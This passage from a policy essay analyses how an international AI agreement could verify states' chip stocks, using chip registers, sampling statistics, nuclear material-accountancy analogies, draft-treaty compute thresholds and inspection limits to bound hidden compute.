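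A verifier with access to invoices and servers wouldn't need the assumptions that produced false limits for El Capitan. An invoice for 46,080 chips gives the right number whatever the buyer paid, and an inspector who counts servers doesn't have to guess how much power each chip needs.

### Old invoices and new factories

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip designers, startups and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and compare them with the clusters that owners declare. International inspectors could check samples of the records, which would expose fewer commercial secrets than handing over all of them.

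Scher and colleagues argue that this would provide some assurance against state-run secret projects, because even classified programs will "likely" have bought through traceable channels "at some point in the supply chain". That is a weaker claim than saying most classified purchases can be traced from end to end. El Capitan's chips would be easy to trace because AMD made them and the government announced the contract. But an invoice may show only that a defense contractor or an obscure reseller bought the servers, in which case the verifier would also need that company's records. If an agency commissioned its own chip, there may be no vendor's invoice.

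Factory monitoring would cover new custom chips if inspectors recognized them as AI chips. The draft would place inspectors at every stage from making memory and logic chips to packaging, testing and assembly. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing AI chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so the task is manageable if their host countries take part.

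### A register of chips

The draft requires each country to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e within 120 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that links them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and would need approval to move chips, normally after 14 days' notice.

Scher and Thiergart propose a similar register. Inspectors would visit declared data centers and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Cameras and perimeter checks would guard against anyone removing chips between visits.

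Random sampling works well for this. If a fraction p of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, then:

Chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check about 300 chips have a 95% chance of noticing. If only 100 chips were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance.

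The verifier subtracts registered chips from the total to get the upper limit, so a registered chip that is no longer in the building would make the limit too low. An unlisted chip is less of a problem because it stays in the residual. Nvidia's inventory at Megaspeed showed that a physical count can expose missing chips.

Scher and Thiergart favor registering chips rather than data centers, partly because small sites are hard to find and partly because a rule covering every data center would include many buildings with no AI chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that non-AI work accounted for more than 80% of data center power. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, and inspecting them would cause a political fight even if they turned out to be irrelevant. A chip register focuses on the equipment the agreement restricts.

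A chip that leaves the system is hard to find again because it is small and looks much like other computer hardware. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring data centers as well.

Several servers could eventually help locate a chip by sending it a signal and timing its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of the server. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to four years to deploy, compared with less than a year for an ordinary register. The method depends on a secret cryptographic key in each chip, and a state that extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place. Classified networks are also usually cut off from the internet, so their chips could not reply, and the verifier would have to count any chip that did not reply as potentially hidden.

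Some of the paperwork for a register already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, US rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to show that those customers do the same for their own customers. But because the rules were part of a decision to allow sales of certain chips to China, they would presumably reveal little about chips that American agencies buy at home.

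### How nuclear inspectors account for plutonium

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have faced a similar problem for decades. Material accountancy is their practice of comparing a plant's declared and measured stocks to see whether anything is missing. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped out − closing stock

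If every measurement were perfect and nobody had stolen anything, MUF would be zero. In practice it almost never is, because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in acid, sticks to pipes and ends up in waste. Operators have to estimate the amount from measured volumes and concentrations.

Measurement error therefore sets the smallest loss that accountancy can reliably detect. Let σ be the standard error of MUF. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds 1.65σ. A loss of exactly 1.65σ would set off that alarm only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65σ larger:

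Smallest reliably detectable loss ≈ 3.3σ

Japan's Rokkasho plant is the usual example of this at a large site. It was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% at a reprocessing plant, or 80 kg a year at Rokkasho. An annual balance could then reliably detect only losses of about 260 kg or more. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one nuclear weapon, so the plant could lose enough for more than 30 weapons before anyone could reliably detect it from the accounts alone. Detecting a loss of 8 kg would require an error of only 0.03%.

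More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. They help less against a slow one, because a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every month. The IAEA therefore also relies on surveillance. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities worldwide.

A large MUF doesn't prove theft, either. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its smaller plant at Tokai was 206 kg of plutonium short after 25 years of operation. It later reduced the gap to 59 kg, partly by revising its estimate of how much had gone into waste.

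The public residual for chips has the same weakness as MUF. If errors in the sales data are strongly correlated, the residual's standard error is 1.2 million H100e, and 3.3σ is about 4 million. A hidden stock would have to be that large, a fifth of all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025, for anyone to detect it reliably from the public accounts.

### Counting is easier than weighing

A chip is a single object, and nobody has to estimate its concentration in a tank. For chips, the balance is:

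Chips unaccounted for = opening stock + new chips + imports − exports − certified scrap − closing stock

If the records are complete, the errors in this balance are clerical. If 0.1% of the entries for a stock of 20 million H100e were wrong, the discrepancy would be at most 20,000 H100e, and inspectors could use serial numbers to identify the chips involved. They could not do the same for 59 kg of plutonium missing from an account. A dishonest owner could copy a serial number onto another chip, but some chips, including the H100, also contain a cryptographic key that is harder to copy.

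The records are incomplete. Companies sold millions of accelerators before anyone proposed a register, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central tracking of them. Those chips have since passed through resellers, bankrupt startups and smugglers. The opening stock is the hardest figure to establish, and a chip missing from the first register will not show up as a loss in later ones.

Chips also break, and a government could hide a large cluster by reporting working chips as broken. If owners scrapped 2% of a world stock of 45 million H100e in a year and kept no proof, 900,000 H100e would be unaccounted for.

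The draft would close this gap by counting every broken or surplus chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. It would also forbid owners from salvaging parts without permission. Governments could buy broken chips to encourage people to hand them in. These rules make the limit safe, but they can't recover evidence about chips that owners threw away earlier.

The older chips will matter less over time because sales are growing quickly. If the world had 200 million H100e in 2029, the 4.5 million that had no named owner at the end of 2025 would be about 2% of the total, and many of those chips would have worn out. But an agreement that began tomorrow would have to deal with all of them, along with the chips sold in 2026.

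### Sixteen chips or half a million

The uncertainty a verifier can tolerate depends on what the agreement prohibits. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, which is 100 times the level at which the ban starts.

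The threshold of 16 H100e follows from those numbers. In 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues expect it to be difficult to enforce, and chose it partly because lower thresholds would be even harder to enforce.

No upper limit from public evidence is nearly that low. A determined public investigation might leave roughly a million H100e untraced, enough for 62,500 clusters of 16. If those chips were all in one place, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in 17 minutes. Even 500 H100e could do it in 23 days on about 0.4 MW, far too little power for a satellite search to detect.

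The draft therefore calls for finding clusters in stages, largest first, rather than relying on a single count. The goal is to have clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Those between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since these would make small clusters more dangerous.

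In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tolerate far more hidden compute. Their scenario proposes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI slowly and make the research public. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. In one branch of the scenario, China still runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million.

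In Plan A, 500,000 missing H100e would be 0.25% of a world stock of 200 million. A million untraced H100e was 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, so Plan A assumes accounting that is 20 times better relative to the stock. Under the 3.3σ rule, a verifier could reliably detect the missing chips only if the standard error were below 0.08% of the stock. Nuclear inspectors could not measure plutonium that precisely at Rokkasho. Chip inspectors might manage it with serial numbers, but only if nearly all chips sold before the deal had been traced or had worn out.

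The argument for tolerating a covert project of that size is that it would progress slowly. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research and development, so the covert project would have around 0.5% as much compute as the open ones. The scenario treats compute as a main driver of progress and calls for the open projects to improve mostly by adding compute, which a covert project can't copy. It also predicts that lie detectors and other new verification technology will make the world very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Even without that technology, it predicts, less confidently, that the world would very likely detect a project of this size.

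Critics disagree about whether this is too cautious or not cautious enough. Some doubt that either country would run a secret AI project, because a government frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would also be afraid of its own project. They add that spies would probably find the project, and that many of its chips would break within about five years with no replacements. The usual reply is that each side would still gain an advantage by cheating a little, however dangerous it thought AI was.

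Nobody has published good failure rates for a hidden cluster, but if 10% of its chips failed each year, 500,000 H100e would fall to about 295,000 after five years and 174,000 after ten. This decline would help the verifier only if factory monitoring kept new chips from reaching the project.

Other critics worry that public research would reach the secret project too. 500,000 H100e is a lot of compute by the standards of late 2026. In 100 days at 35% utilization, it could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which matches Vladimir Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next, larger model. Plan A's assumption is acceptable if the concern is how far the secret project lags behind the open ones, but much less so if any model above a fixed level of ability would be dangerous.

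The danger of a hidden stock of chips also depends on how much compute an agreement leaves running openly. If countries dismantled most of their chip factories and clusters, 100,000 hidden GPUs could put their owner ahead of everyone else. A larger hidden stock would be tolerable under an agreement that kept more open compute running.

None of these registers would cover the billions of phones and personal computers that people own, which a state could in principle link together for compute. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model this way would take 5–10% of all such devices in the world. No government could assemble that many secretly, so leaving them out does little harm for now.

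### Looking for what nobody declared

A register covers only what its parties declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what they appear to be and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second check includes looking for hidden data centers and for large collections of chips spread over many places.

For both tasks, the paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence:

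- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar quantities
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The first three layers would give detailed evidence about known chips. A power meter, for example, could show how much computing a data center had done, and inspectors could compare this with the work its owner had declared. But a device attached to a registered chip can't reveal an unregistered one. Security features inside a chip could help with that only if the chip needed regular permission to keep running. All three also need more research before they could withstand a determined government.

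The layers that depend on people are available now and could expose a secret site directly. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might talk. How well this works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, which nobody can measure in advance, and it may work better in some countries than in others. The draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but they would still have to find a way to leave the country.

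Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence need little or none. Inspections of data centers and chip factories need consent, and location tracking needs changes to the hardware. The ordering is useful because a state that is about to cheat can withdraw its consent. An upper limit that depends on inspections would then become less useful over time, but this wouldn't affect one based on satellite images.

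If intelligence pointed to a particular building, the draft would allow a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that the host country has not declared. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

Two of the conditions weaken this. First, inspectors can make only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If 500 buildings could plausibly hide a cluster and only one did, 20 random visits would have a 4% chance of finding it, so inspectors would need good intelligence about where to look. Second, the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be its first members, and the inspection article does not exclude the accused country from the decision, so either could apparently veto a visit to its own site.

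### Sites that stay closed

A verifier most needs access to intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, but is least likely to get it there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these agencies may want no monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. The draft would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

Arms-control negotiators call this kind of compromise managed access. The host may cover equipment, choose the inspectors' route and restrict what they measure, as long as the inspectors can still check the claim. At a code-breaking center, inspectors might confirm that a room contained no AI accelerators without learning what its ordinary processors did. This is easier if the AI chips are in a separate building, and the draft calls for countries to keep AI and non-AI hardware apart where they can.

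Inspectors may also be able to estimate an upper limit on a site's compute without going inside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but could not enter the plants. Chips would be much harder to monitor this way because a small van can carry two servers holding a total of 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to check nearly every vehicle that entered.

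A limit on the site's electricity would be easier to enforce. A government could agree that a secret site will draw no more than 20 MW, and inspectors could seal a meter and a circuit breaker on the only power line. They would learn nothing about the work inside, but with chips as efficient as those in Building 3 at Omaha, the site could run at most about 28,000 H100e at once. At the efficiency projected for Building 5, the same 20 MW would support about 100,000, so the agreement would have to lower the power limit as chips improved. Inspectors would also need to confirm there was no generator inside.

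The alternative is to limit the number of chips. Inspectors could count sealed servers entering the site and require the return of old ones before admitting replacements. The count would stay valid as chips became more efficient, although the site's compute in H100e would still rise with each replacement. At an existing site, inspectors would first need to know how many chips were already there. If the host refused to let them look, they would have to assume that all of the site's power fed accelerators.

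Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because doing so makes verification much harder. The US Army's offer of land on its bases for data centers goes against this advice.

Governments have good reasons to refuse access even if they are not cheating. An hourly power reading could show when an intelligence agency was unusually busy. A list of secret computing sites would also tell an enemy what to bomb, and a more precise list would give the other side both more assurance and more help in planning an attack. This risk is hard to separate from the purpose of some agreements. Scher and colleagues, for example, want countries to gather their chips in declared facilities partly because these would be easier to disable if a country broke the deal.

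States have sometimes accepted such risks. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons and shared nearly all the flight data from their missile tests. But each could still keep a deterrent that the other could not target by hiding missile submarines at sea. A data center can't move, and an enemy may need to know little more than its location to target it.

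A treaty could treat refusal itself as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide. That presumption works when refusal is unusual. If every major power closes its intelligence sites to foreigners, a refusal reveals very little, and the verifier has to add each closed site's full capacity to the limit:

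Hidden compute ≤ untraced older chips + uncertified scrap + missed production + capacity of closed sites

An agreement might start from the 20.2 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025. If investigators traced 90% of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 450,000 would remain. If owners could not prove they had destroyed another 1% of the world's stock, that would add about 200,000. Ten closed sites with 20 MW each would add about 280,000 at Building 3's efficiency. The upper limit on hidden compute would then be about 930,000 H100e, even if inspectors missed no production. With chips as efficient as those projected for Building 5, the ten closed sites alone could hold a million H100e.
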